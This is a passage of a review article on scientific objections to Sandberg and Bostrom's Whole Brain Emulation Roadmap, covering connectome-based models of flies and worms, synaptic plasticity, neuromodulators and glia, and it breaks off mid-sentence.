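# Scientific objections to the Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap

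## What the 2008 roadmap claimed

Whole brain emulation, usually called mind uploading in popular writing, is the idea of building a computer model of one particular brain, close enough to its internal workings that the model behaves as the original did. The best-known case for its feasibility is *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In it, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that engineers could achieve emulation by extending technology that already existed, perhaps before mid-century. Fifteen years later, the organisers of Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) knew of no comprehensive evaluation since, which is one reason the report still draws objections.

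### The brain and the three steps

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites. When it fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down another fibre called the axon. A synapse is a junction where one neuron signals to another, usually by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter. The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which through synapses, though some authors use the word more broadly for everything one can infer from microscope images of the tissue. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how neurons and synapses respond. Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells, including astrocytes, which surround synapses.

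An emulation project would start by scanning a preserved brain. Technicians would fix the tissue chemically or freeze it, cut it into extremely thin slices and image them, most likely with electron microscopes. Sandberg and Bostrom chose this method, although it destroys the brain, because it was the technologically simplest approach and already worked on small samples.

Next, software would turn the images into a model. It would line up the slices, trace the membrane of every cell, find the synapses, sort the cells into types, and estimate quantities that the pictures do not directly show, such as how strongly each synapse acts. The last step is to run the model on a computer, connected to a simulated or robotic body and some kind of environment. (People deprived of sensation and movement show mental deficits within days, so a human emulation would need both.)

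### Emulation, simulation and understanding

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run another's software by reproducing what its processor and memory do, without modelling the electronics underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom give a definition in a footnote. Describe a system by its state x(t), its inputs I and its outputs O(t):

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the other only if it also follows the same internal rule, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A program that reproduced a person's answers through a different internal process would therefore be only a simulation.

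Read strictly, the definition would rule out emulating brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and in a chaotic system tiny initial differences grow until two runs diverge. The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap therefore suggests a looser standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done. Under this standard, it is a weak objection that a copy would soon diverge from its original.

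The roadmap's working definition says that an emulation contains "all relevant properties" of the brain, so much depends on which properties are relevant. *Everything and More*, a critical paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, argues that if these are just the wiring, the job is very hard but looks feasible, and if they include neurochemical details, the way forward is much less clear. The field still works with roughly the 2008 distinction. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, also define an emulation as a model that matches outputs by implementing the same internal dynamics "at a chosen biophysical level", and most of the disagreement is over which level to choose.

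Sandberg and Bostrom's boldest claim is that people could copy the brain without understanding it as a whole. A project would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Suppose that rhythmic firing across the cortex binds the features of an object into one percept. If the rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of those will produce it, even if the modellers don't know what it is for.

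In *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap*, a guest post on a blog about cryonics and related subjects, Clow (2010) agreed that the ambitious part of the project fails without this hypothesis, and suspected that it may be true. But he thought researchers would have to learn a lot more about the whole system just to find out which low-level facts and rules they need. The *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* partly accepts this, saying that emulation requires some functional understanding, if only to recognise which data are relevant and to test the results.

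### The assumptions

Sandberg and Bostrom set out six scientific assumptions. In plain words:

- Computability: a computer can calculate whatever the brain does, or, if some of it is beyond computation, that part makes no difference to behaviour.
- Non-organicism: it is enough to understand the component parts and how they interact.
- Scale separation: somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is a level of detail at which one can predict larger-scale behaviour without tracking the smaller parts in detail.
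- Component tractability: scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately.
- Simulation tractability: a computer that someone could actually build can run the model.
- Brain-centredness: accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, not of the entire body.

Scientists have mainly attacked scale separation and component tractability. They doubt that a model can leave out molecules, or that anyone knows the rules of neurons and synapses well enough to write them down. Doubts about simulation tractability concern cost and dates. Fewer people dispute computability, and those who do are mostly physicists who think quantum effects matter to the mind. Brain-centredness looks like the safest of the six assumptions. *Everything and More* treats the body as a minor obstacle at most, since supplying inputs, outputs and some objects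 to interact with is far easier than copying a brain.

The list omits the assumption that a scan can recover the information the model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss it among their "main uncertainties", but it is as important as any of the six. Clow was fairly relaxed about computing power but thought scanning was hard "to the point of impossibility".

### Eleven levels of detail

The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap uses a scale of levels to address how much detail an emulation needs. It adapted the scale from one that John Fiala, who had worked on reconstructing synapses from electron micrographs, brought to the workshop that led to the roadmap.

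| Level | Name | What the model contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Whole mental functions, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Neurons that fire, and synapses whose state changes |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Level 4 plus ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
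| 6 | Metabolome | Level 5 plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Proteome | Level 6 plus concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Level 7 plus the way proteins assemble |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Level 8 plus where the complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Level 9 plus the position of each molecule |
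| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The level numbers rise as the detail gets finer, although Sandberg and Bostrom call the low-numbered levels "higher". A coarse model needs little computing power, but its builders must already know what each brain region computes. A very fine model rests on well-understood physics but needs enormous amounts of data and computation. They looked for a workable compromise in the middle.

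At level 4, the spiking model, each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The model leaves out the neuron's shape, so an input far out on a dendrite has the same effect as one near the cell body unless the modeller adds a difference. Synapses can still strengthen, weaken or fatigue with use. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues set a similar minimum for a brain emulation. It must include approximately all the neurons, modelled at least as points, with an accurate synaptic connectome, diverse cell types and enough time resolution to capture individual spikes.

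Level 5, the electrophysiological model, adds the neuron's shape. The modeller divides the neuron into compartments, treats the membrane of each as a capacitor and its ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) as variable resistors, and solves the resulting equations. In a passive fibre, voltage fades with distance x as V(x) = V₀e^(−x/λ), where λ is typically 2 to 5 millimetres. If compartments are a twentieth of λ long, the voltages in neighbouring compartments differ by about 5 per cent, which modellers usually accept. Densely branched neurons need compartments of 10 micrometres or less. Modellers include this detail because the dendrites of one neuron may combine signals in ways that a single threshold unit cannot reproduce.

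Level 6 adds chemistry by modeling how much of each neurotransmitter or metabolite a compartment contains, without representing individual molecules. Level 7 is the first to include proteins.

### The workshop poll

Sandberg and Bostrom focused on levels 4 to 6 because of an informal poll. The Institute had held a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. According to Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), the invited experts came from areas such as computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology. The roadmap lists thirteen participants. Besides Fiala, they included Kenneth Hayworth and Bruce McCormick, who developed machines for slicing and imaging brain tissue, and Randal Koene, who worked on software that grows artificial neural tissue. Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas wrote on nanotechnology, Robin Hanson is an economist, and Toby Ord, Nick Shackel and Rebecca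 Roache are philosophers. The other three were Todd Huffman, Eugene Leitl and Peter Passaro.

The group's consensus "appeared to be level 4‐6". Two people were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. For levels 4‐6, the group wanted a scan with volume elements of 5×5×50 nanometres. The thinnest axons and the necks of synaptic spines (the small stalks on which many synapses sit) can be 50 nanometres across or less, so resolving them takes an image resolution about ten times finer than 50 nanometres.

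The poll is very weak evidence about the brain. The roadmap gives neither the wording of the question nor the number of votes. The participants were a small invited group, and some had a professional interest in the technology. Carboncopies, an organisation planning an updated roadmap, describes the 2008 text as a compilation of the participants' own contributions, so they were not outside judges of it. The question was what resolution emulation would require, not whether it would work. The result is best read as a planning assumption by informed people.

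Other informed people have guessed differently. Clow's "gut instinct" was at least level 8, because a protein's shape determines what it does. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* describes a much larger poll, in which 312 neuroscientists gave an average probability of 40 per cent that emulating a human brain might one day be possible. They too agreed on little about what memories are physically made of.

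There is also a mismatch within the workshop's consensus, because a scan at 5×5×50 nanometres could meet its target for geometry and still leave out the chemistry that a level 6 model requires. Sandberg and Bostrom write that existing microscopes already had enough resolution for level 5 and coarser levels. For finer levels, which include level 6, they write that sharper images would hardly help, because those levels require ways to map proteins and other molecules.

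### A human brain or a particular person's

The roadmap ranks its criteria for success. The lowest are an inventory of parts, a complete scan, and a database combining the two. Criterion 3 is a model that shows basic brain-like activity, such as a waking state or slow-wave sleep. Criterion 4 is a "species generic" emulation, with the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn. Criterion 5 is an individual emulation, whose activity resembles that of the scanned brain more than that of any other brain, and which keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. An emulated pet, for example, should be recognisable as that particular animal. Sandberg and Bostrom list consciousness and personal identity above these but mostly do not address them.

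The gap between criteria 4 and 5 matters because some objections apply only to criterion 5. If scanning damages part of the tissue, the Roadmap proposes filling the hole with generic neurons and connections drawn from statistics. That may be good enough for a generic brain, but it may erase what made a particular person's brain theirs, and the Roadmap notes that deviations from the standard pattern may be especially important in that case. The objection that memories depend on molecules no scan can see also applies only to criterion 5, because a generic brain could start with typical values and learn afresh. But if neurons cannot compute properly without some chemistry that the model lacks, neither criterion can be met. Clow thought a generic emulation was "probably feasible, eventually", emulating a specific person was a lot harder, and emulating a specific dead person was probably impossible.

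### What the authors conceded

Sandberg and Bostrom called the document a first draft and stressed that much of it was speculative. They adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule of "falsifiable design", under which anyone proposing an untested technology should list the assumptions that no laboratory has checked and suggest experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. The main experiment they proposed was to emulate small pieces of nervous system at several levels of detail and compare each version with the real tissue. If a coarse version reproduces the functions that matter, scale separation holds for that piece.

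The Roadmap also says that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain were shown to have no suitable scale separation, as turbulent fluids have none. This is a real concession, though critics usually make the weaker claim that a cut-off exists but lies deeper than level 6. A deeper cut-off would make emulation harder, possibly impractical, without ruling it out in principle. The Roadmap itself mentions that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decisions. This finding counts against models that average over groups of neurons, but not against spiking models, which represent each neuron separately.

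The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap called the middle step, estimating a model's parameters from images, "the hardest and currently least understood issue". For example, "silent" synapses lack a receptor they need to respond normally, but they look like any other synapse in electron micrographs. The roadmap concluded that a scan would probably need an additional method to detect that receptor.

Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate in 2008, though they were not claiming that the attempt would succeed. Zanichelli and colleagues judged that by 2025 neuroscientists were collecting enough data to emulate brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as the fruit fly's, but that nobody had yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any organism's brain.

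Judging the roadmap therefore requires deciding whether a map of a brain's wiring is enough to predict what the brain will do. If it is not, the next questions are how much chemistry the model must add and whether simple rules can replace the molecules. It also matters whether scanners and computers will be able to handle that level of detail by the time the roadmap projected.

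## Can a brain's activity be predicted from its wiring?

In *Connectome* (2012), Sebastian Seung, a computational neuroscientist then at MIT, argued to a general audience that the brain's wiring makes us who we are. In the last chapters he asked whether you are your connectome. If so, a full record of which neurons connect, how strongly, and how those connections change would amount to a copy of you.

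Seung qualified his answer because neurons can also affect one another outside synapses. Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* reports his view that if these interactions turn out to be essential, an upload might have to include every atom of the brain. He thought the computing power for that was out of the question unless our descendants survive for "galactic timescales". But going from wiring to atoms skips most of the roadmap's finer levels, and level 6 might already cover chemicals drifting between cells.

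When a journalist asked whether uploading would ever happen, Seung declined to guess. In an email quoted in Scientific American's *Will You Live Forever or until Your Next Software Release*, he called such questions "purely matters of opinion". He added that transhumanists (people who hope to overcome human limits, including death, through technology) see him as working for their cause whether or not he believes in it. He has since moved closer to the project with a start-up, Memazing, which Vance described in December 2025 in *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain*.

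### Synapses that keep changing

Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University who models brain circuits, argued in an October 2015 *New York Times* essay that a connectome would fall far short of what uploading requires. The essay, "Will You Ever Be Able to Upload Your Brain?", was a response to hopes for uploading in general, not to the roadmap. A blog post by a reader who agreed with him, *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation*, reproduces the core of his argument.

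Suppose neuron A makes a synapse onto neuron B. To predict what B will do, a modeller needs to know the synapse's strength, meaning how large an electrical response each signal from A will cause in B. Miller wrote that a connectome might supply an average strength, but the actual strength varies. Every signal from A changes it, often sharply, over periods from thousandths of a second to tens of seconds. Learning can alter both the overall strength and the pattern of those short-term changes over minutes to years, and the details differ from synapse to synapse. Miller compared a model with one fixed strength per connection to a description of air traffic that gives only the average number of flights between each pair of airports.

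Miller then asked why synapses are so complicated. Each contains multiple copies of more than 1,000 different proteins. Part of the reason may be that a synapse has to control how easily it changes, as well as how strong it is. If every synapse changed easily, new memories would overwrite old ones, and if none did, nobody could learn anything new. On the best current theories, Miller wrote, each synapse continually adjusts its own changeability based on its past activity. Two synapses of the same strength could therefore respond quite differently to the same experience.

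Miller saw no reason in principle why someone could not achieve emulation in the very far future.

The Brain Preservation Foundation, which runs a prize for preserving whole brains and has Seung among its advisers, replied in 2015 with *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think*. The reply emphasised Miller's concession. It noted that some models, such as the Blue Brain Project's simulation of a piece of rat cortex, already go beyond a single fixed strength. The foundation saw no reason why future models could not add changing synapses and adapting dendrites if these prove relevant, and it doubted that a system as noisy as the brain relies on individual molecules. It also raised the question of what an emulation is for, since someone who mainly wants to keep their memories might accept species-average values for whatever governs how readily their synapses change.

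This answer is good for models but weaker for measurement. Researchers can learn the rule by which a type of synapse weakens or strengthens from experiments on other brains, and even a level 4 model can include it. But the current state of each synapse in a particular brain has to come from the scan. If a synapse's changeability depends on proteins that leave no visible trace, adding a variable for it to the model won't supply its value. The fast changes matter less here because they last for seconds, so they can hardly store a person's old memories.

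### Two meanings of "connectome"

A month before Miller's essay, two other neuroscientists had argued about what a scan can reveal. Michael Hendricks of McGill University studies *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons whose connections biologists had known for 30 years. He wrote in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2015 that if anyone could upload or even roughly simulate an animal, it should be this one, but that the map of its connections was not enough. In his view, a synapse suggests that two neurons may affect each other but reveals "little or nothing about the nature of this relationship".

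In *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth called this "incredibly misleading". He had taken part in the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap and was president of the Brain Preservation Foundation. He argued that the worm is hard to simulate because researchers know too little about how its types of neuron and synapse behave, and that the case for uploading assumes decades of side experiments will have supplied that knowledge. He gave the retina as an example. Scientists already know a good deal about what the synapses between its main cell types do, so he thought the connectome alone would show whether a given output cell responds to light or to dark at the centre of its patch of the visual field. Electron micrographs also give information about how strong a synapse is. He then asked Hendricks whether scientists who knew all the electrophysiology of the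 worm in general could really not tell from one worm's connectome whether it had learned to avoid a smell.

Hendricks replied with the example of worms, which remember the salt concentration at which they starved and avoid it afterwards. Ohno and colleagues found in 2014 that this learning depends on one form of the insulin receptor, called DAF-2c, moving to the region of a neuron's synapses. *The cadherin domains and the kinesin-binding intracellular domain of CASY-1/calsyntenin*, a later paper from the same laboratory, reports that a protein called CASY-1 attaches the receptor to a molecular motor that carries it there, and that worms with a faulty version of CASY-1 are bad at learning the avoidance. *DAF-16/FOXO promotes taste avoidance learning independently of axonal insulin-like signaling* reports that worms with only this form of the receptor disabled were much worse at learning the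 avoidance, but still responded normally to salt after training with food. As far as Hendricks recalled, there was no evidence that the shape or connections of any cell had changed, though he said he knew of nobody who had checked with an electron microscope.

Robert McIntyre, who had developed one of the methods competing for the preservation prize, thought the two men meant different things by "connectome". Hendricks meant a graph in which neurons are featureless dots joined by lines. Hayworth meant everything an expert could infer from detailed electron micrographs, including each cell's type and therefore some of the molecules in its synapses. McIntyre agreed with Hendricks that the graph is not enough to simulate a worm, but asked him which details could be missing from both the micrographs and a complete general knowledge of worms.

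The roadmap's middle step relies on the broader meaning too. In that sense, "the connectome is enough" is true only if every difference that matters leaves a visible mark. The silent synapses that Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned are an exception, and the travelling insulin receptor may be another. Researchers could test whether it is by imaging trained and untrained worms and asking an observer to sort the images without knowing which worms were trained.

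### Same wiring, different activity

Two neurons can look the same in a wiring diagram with perfectly accurate weights and still respond differently to the same inputs, because the diagram leaves out their firing thresholds. Suppose neurons P and Q each receive three inputs, with weights of +3, +2 and −1. When all three inputs are active, each neuron's total is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. P fires because its threshold is 3, while Q stays silent because its threshold is 5. If P and Q also send signals to cells that send signals back, the difference can spread through the whole network.

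Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the extent of this problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025). *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, a paper on making artificial networks resemble the cortex, summarizes this theoretical work. A connectome alone often doesn't determine a network's activity, because one wiring diagram is compatible with many patterns of activity. But recordings from a small subset of the neurons can determine which pattern is right.

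The example above illustrates why recordings help. If a recording shows that P fires at a total of 4 but not at 2, its threshold must be above 2 and no higher than 4. Now suppose that P excites a third neuron, R, strongly enough to make it fire, and that nothing else makes R fire. Recording from R then also narrows down P's threshold, even without an electrode near P.

This is encouraging for fly researchers, but it fits less well with the roadmap's plan to scan a preserved brain, because only a living brain has activity to record. For a generic emulation, researchers could use recordings from other members of the species. To emulate a particular person, they would have to record from that person's neurons before death, or hope that cells of the same type are similar enough across people to use values from others.

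In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system, then trained it on a visual task to set the properties the wiring didn't specify. The trained model's predictions matched recordings from real flies in dozens of experiments. They also found that this strategy is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected, as real neurons are.

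### A fly brain with fixed strengths

If the air-traffic comparison is right, a model with one fixed strength per connection ought to do badly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built such a model for the whole central brain of the fruit fly. They began with FlyWire, a connectome made from electron microscope images, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron has a voltage v that follows two equations:

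dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T, dg/dt = −g/τ

Here g is the input from other neurons, which decays with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The voltage v leaks back towards its resting value, V_rest, of −52 millivolts with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The spike then adds 0.275 millivolts to the g of each downstream neuron for every synapse between the two cells, or subtracts it if the sending neuron's predicted neurotransmitter is inhibitory.

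The 0.275 is the only free parameter. Every neuron has the same threshold, synapses never change, and a neuron with no input never fires. In the roadmap's terms, this is a level 4 model without changing synapses.

When the team activated sugar-sensing neurons in the model, a motor neuron called MN9, which helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the real strengths. Earlier work had suggested that one class of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt, but in the model these neurons inhibited feeding, though not enough to prevent it when the sugar signal was strong. The team confirmed both predictions in living flies.

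Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of their model's predictions, and 91 per cent agreed with experiment. The predictions were about such things as whether a neuron responds to sugar, or whether activating it makes the proboscis extend. The researchers did not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate. Many of the predictions were easy. In one experiment they used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and the model was right about 101 of them, or 95 per cent. But only 14 of the types made flies extend the proboscis, so someone who always guessed "no" would have scored 87 per cent. The model correctly identified 10 of those 14. Without this experiment the overall score drops to 84 per cent, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

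The model failed on a cell type called Phantom, which appears to be inhibitory. The modelled network is silent at rest, so Phantom has nothing to inhibit. The model also failed on Usnea, which may work through neuropeptides, small protein-like signalling molecules. When the team blocked a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced. The model leaves out neuropeptides, along with the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between cells, and internal states. Shiu and colleagues expect it to do badly in circuits that depend heavily on signals outside synapses, the same condition Seung gives.

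These results weaken Miller's comparison but don't refute his argument. Average strengths are enough to predict which neurons take part in a short reflex. But Miller was mainly concerned with a mind that learns, and a model whose synapses never change can't test that. The model also can't show whether an emulation would preserve an individual. The FlyWire fly was dead, and the team ran its experiments on other flies, so the model's successful predictions are about what flies have in common. They are evidence for a generic emulation, the roadmap's criterion 4, but have little bearing on criterion 5.

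### The fly with a body

Shiu later joined Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco. In March 2026 its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". That figure matches the model's overall score from 2024, before it had a body, and many of the predictions scored then were about neural activity, not behaviour. Tangermann, in *Researchers Upload Fly’s Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, gave 95 per cent, which matches the score for the 106 cell types alone. He also quoted Eon's co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, who called the fly "a copy of a biological brain" and said that getting to a mouse was now a question "of scale, not of kind".

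Eon's contribution was the link between the brain model and a simulated body, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not released the code for it. The body, NeuroMechFly, is an existing physics simulation from researchers in Lausanne. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique, explains how the loop works. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads the activity of a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands out of the brain and converts it into an instruction such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom". Controllers already trained to move the body carry out the instruction, the fly's sensory input changes, and the cycle repeats. Eon's fly has none of the roughly 15,000 neurons in the ventral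 nerve cord (the insect's version of a spinal cord) that turn commands into leg movements in a living fly.

Andregg conceded that the fly cannot form long-term memories, because the model has no rule for changing its synapses. He also said that Eon could not trace the motor neurons, because nobody had scanned the body. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) was even more cautious. It called the fly a work in progress and said that the team had chosen some of the links between brain and body "somewhat arbitrarily", that the visual activity in the video was "somewhat decorative", and that nobody should yet take the work as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does.

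*No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues, most damagingly, that a short script could have produced much the same video. The script would only need to trigger grooming when the body is dusty, feeding when it finds sugar, and walking otherwise, because the controllers can already produce each of these behaviours. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* similarly argues that such a body could make even random signals look like fly behaviour.

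The brain model may still be useful, since the 2024 shuffling test suggests that a scrambled connectome would rarely have triggered feeding. But the video adds little to that evidence. Eon could have learned more by running the same body with scrambled connections and comparing the results.

Andregg argued in his defence that uploading comes in degrees. His critics answered that by this standard the 2024 model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. Hayworth, who had argued against Hendricks that a connectome could be enough, also called Eon's video misleading. He said that fly researchers most need a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that completing it could take decades. In 2015, he had been counting on side experiments to provide this information.

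The Carboncopies Foundation wants a harder test, in which the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly isn't performing a task. Some of the missing wiring is now available. According to *ApproxBrain* (2026), the connectomes of the adult fly's central nervous system and ventral nerve cord were effectively complete by November 2026, so modellers can start to replace the borrowed walking controllers with the fly's own circuits.

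## Can the chemistry and the molecules be simplified?

Sandberg and Bostrom expected most of the chemical objections. They listed thirteen complications that a simple model of neurons and synapses might leave out. For each, they informally estimated how likely an emulation was to need it and how much trouble it would then cause.

| Complication | Would an emulation need it? | How big a problem? |
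|---|---|---|
| Synapses that change with recent use | Very likely | Minor |
| Undiscovered neurotransmitters and neuromodulators | Very likely | Minor |
| Undiscovered ion channels | Very likely | Minor |
| Spinal cord | Likely | Minor |
| Volume transmission (signals that diffuse between cells) | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| The body's chemical environment | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| New neurons and regrowing branches | Somewhat likely | Medium |
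| Glia | Possible | Minor |
| Ephaptic effects (one neuron's currents acting directly on its neighbours) | Possible | Medium |
| The brain's activity at the moment of scanning | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| Analog computation | Very unlikely | Profound |
| True randomness | Very unlikely | Medium to profound |

So critics who bring up neuromodulators or glia are not naming anything the two authors forgot. The dispute is mostly about the right-hand column.

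Sandberg and Bostrom call modelling all the modulatory interactions "a sizeable challenge". The neuromodulator row in their table covers only chemicals that hadn't yet been discovered, and they rated it "minor" because new modulators should resemble the known ones. Biologists then knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and expected to find around 50 more. The table has no row for the 200 known neuromodulators, so "minor" describes only the difficulty of adding one more once researchers have learned to model the rest.

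The Roadmap calls some complications profound, but it considers all of them very unlikely, and its reasons are good. People wake from comas and survive near-drowning in icy water after their brain activity has stopped, so losing the activity at the moment of scanning would probably erase only the most recent memories. *Structural brain preservation* (2024), a review by supporters of preserving brains, adds that surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain is electrically silent, with no major effect on long-term memory. Quantum computation is unlikely because quantum states in neurons should break down about ten billion times faster than neurons signal. Analog computation is unlikely to be an obstacle because a 16-bit number can divide a range of 100 millivolts into steps of about 1.5 microvolts, well below the tens of microvolts of background noise in recordings from brain tissue.

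### One circuit, several rhythms

A neuromodulator can change what a circuit does without changing which neurons are connected. Suppose neuron A excites B with strength 3 and C with strength 1, and B and C each need an input of 2 to fire. When A fires, B fires and C doesn't. Now suppose a chemical halves the strength of the first synapse and triples that of the second. The strengths become 1.5 and 3, so when A fires, C fires and B doesn't.

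The classic real example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Eve Marder and others have spent decades applying neuromodulators to it. Its connections are well known, yet the same cells produce different rhythms depending on which chemicals are present, and some neurons can switch from one rhythm to another. Marder and Cornelia Bargmann, who studies the worm *C. elegans*, argued in "From the connectome to brain function" (*Nature Methods*, 2013) that this holds for nervous systems generally. They consider a wiring diagram valuable, but think it contains many possible circuits and that modulators help to select the active one.

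Sandberg and Bostrom also cite the lobster's ganglion, as one of the few networks for which modellers had come close to matching the real system in detail. Both uses of the example are fair, because a model can include modulators, and a level 6 model does so by definition, but it took decades of experiments to learn what they do to 30 neurons. The work also grows quickly if modulators affect one another. With 200 modulators, a researcher would have to measure the effects of each one and of 19,900 pairs in each type of cell.

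### Stimulating a worm's neurons one by one

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how far the worm's signals depart from its wiring. They bred worms whose neurons fire in response to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. They held 113 of these worms still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds, and filmed the other neurons in the head. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 per cent of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of the recorded pairs, about 6 per cent, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

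The team then predicted the same responses from anatomy. Their model took the strength of each connection from the connectome and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression, and it let signals travel along every path. Pairs with large predicted responses did respond more strongly on average, but the model predicted the size of the responses poorly. Its R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. The team next had a computer find the best strength and sign for every known connection, which improved the fit but still left it poor.

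Part of the gap comes from signals that bypass synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides into the fluid around them, and any cell with the right receptor can respond. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts this kind of release. The mutants had proportionally fewer working connections, and their activity matched the wiring somewhat better. In 53 pairs of neurons, a signal present in normal worms was absent in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate without synapses. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that should not have responded according to the model. Some of these peptide signals acted in less than a second, so a modeller can't treat peptides as only a slow background influence.

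The 53 pairs are about 4 per cent of the working connections, though the team considers that a lower bound. Even the mutants matched the wiring poorly, so much of the mismatch must have other causes. One may be the model, which relies on assumed time constants. The worms were also unusual, because they were immobilised and came from a strain that crawls at a fifth of the normal speed or less. Peptides spread by diffusion, so they may matter more in a tiny worm than in a mammal.

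Most predictions from the fly model that Shiu and colleagues built with fixed connection strengths were yes-or-no answers about short reflexes, while the worm model had to predict the size of every response. This difference may explain why the fly model's success seems to conflict with the worm result. The worm's wiring also helps predict whether a response will be large or small.

In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023), Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues drafted a map of the wireless signals by combining anatomy with each cell's gene expression and laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors. This helps the defenders, at least for worms, but an electron micrograph of a brain contains neither the gene expression nor the receptor data. Modellers can also test their simulations against the measured atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces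 C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) compares a simulated atlas for a small group of neurons with the measured one.

### Glia

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that an emulation would need at least ten times as much storage if glia process information in fine detail. They expected computing needs to rise much less, because calcium signals in glia change over seconds. A simple calculation supports this. If a model updates its neurons 10,000 times a second and its glia 10 times a second, ten glial compartments for every neuronal one add only 1 per cent to the number of updates.

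Their "possible" now looks too low because of three papers published together in *Science* in May 2025. They concern noradrenaline, a neuromodulator that the brain releases during arousal, or its insect counterparts. For about 80 years, most researchers assumed that noradrenaline acts mainly on neurons. In *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, the preprint of one of the papers, Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in slices of mouse hippocampus, where noradrenaline weakens synapses. Deleting the relevant receptor from neurons didn't change this effect, but deleting it from astrocytes abolished it. The astrocytes act through ATP, which enzymes outside the cell convert into adenosine, and adenosine makes neurons release less neurotransmitter. When the team used light to make the brain's own noradrenaline fibres fire, the synapses weakened within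 20 seconds.

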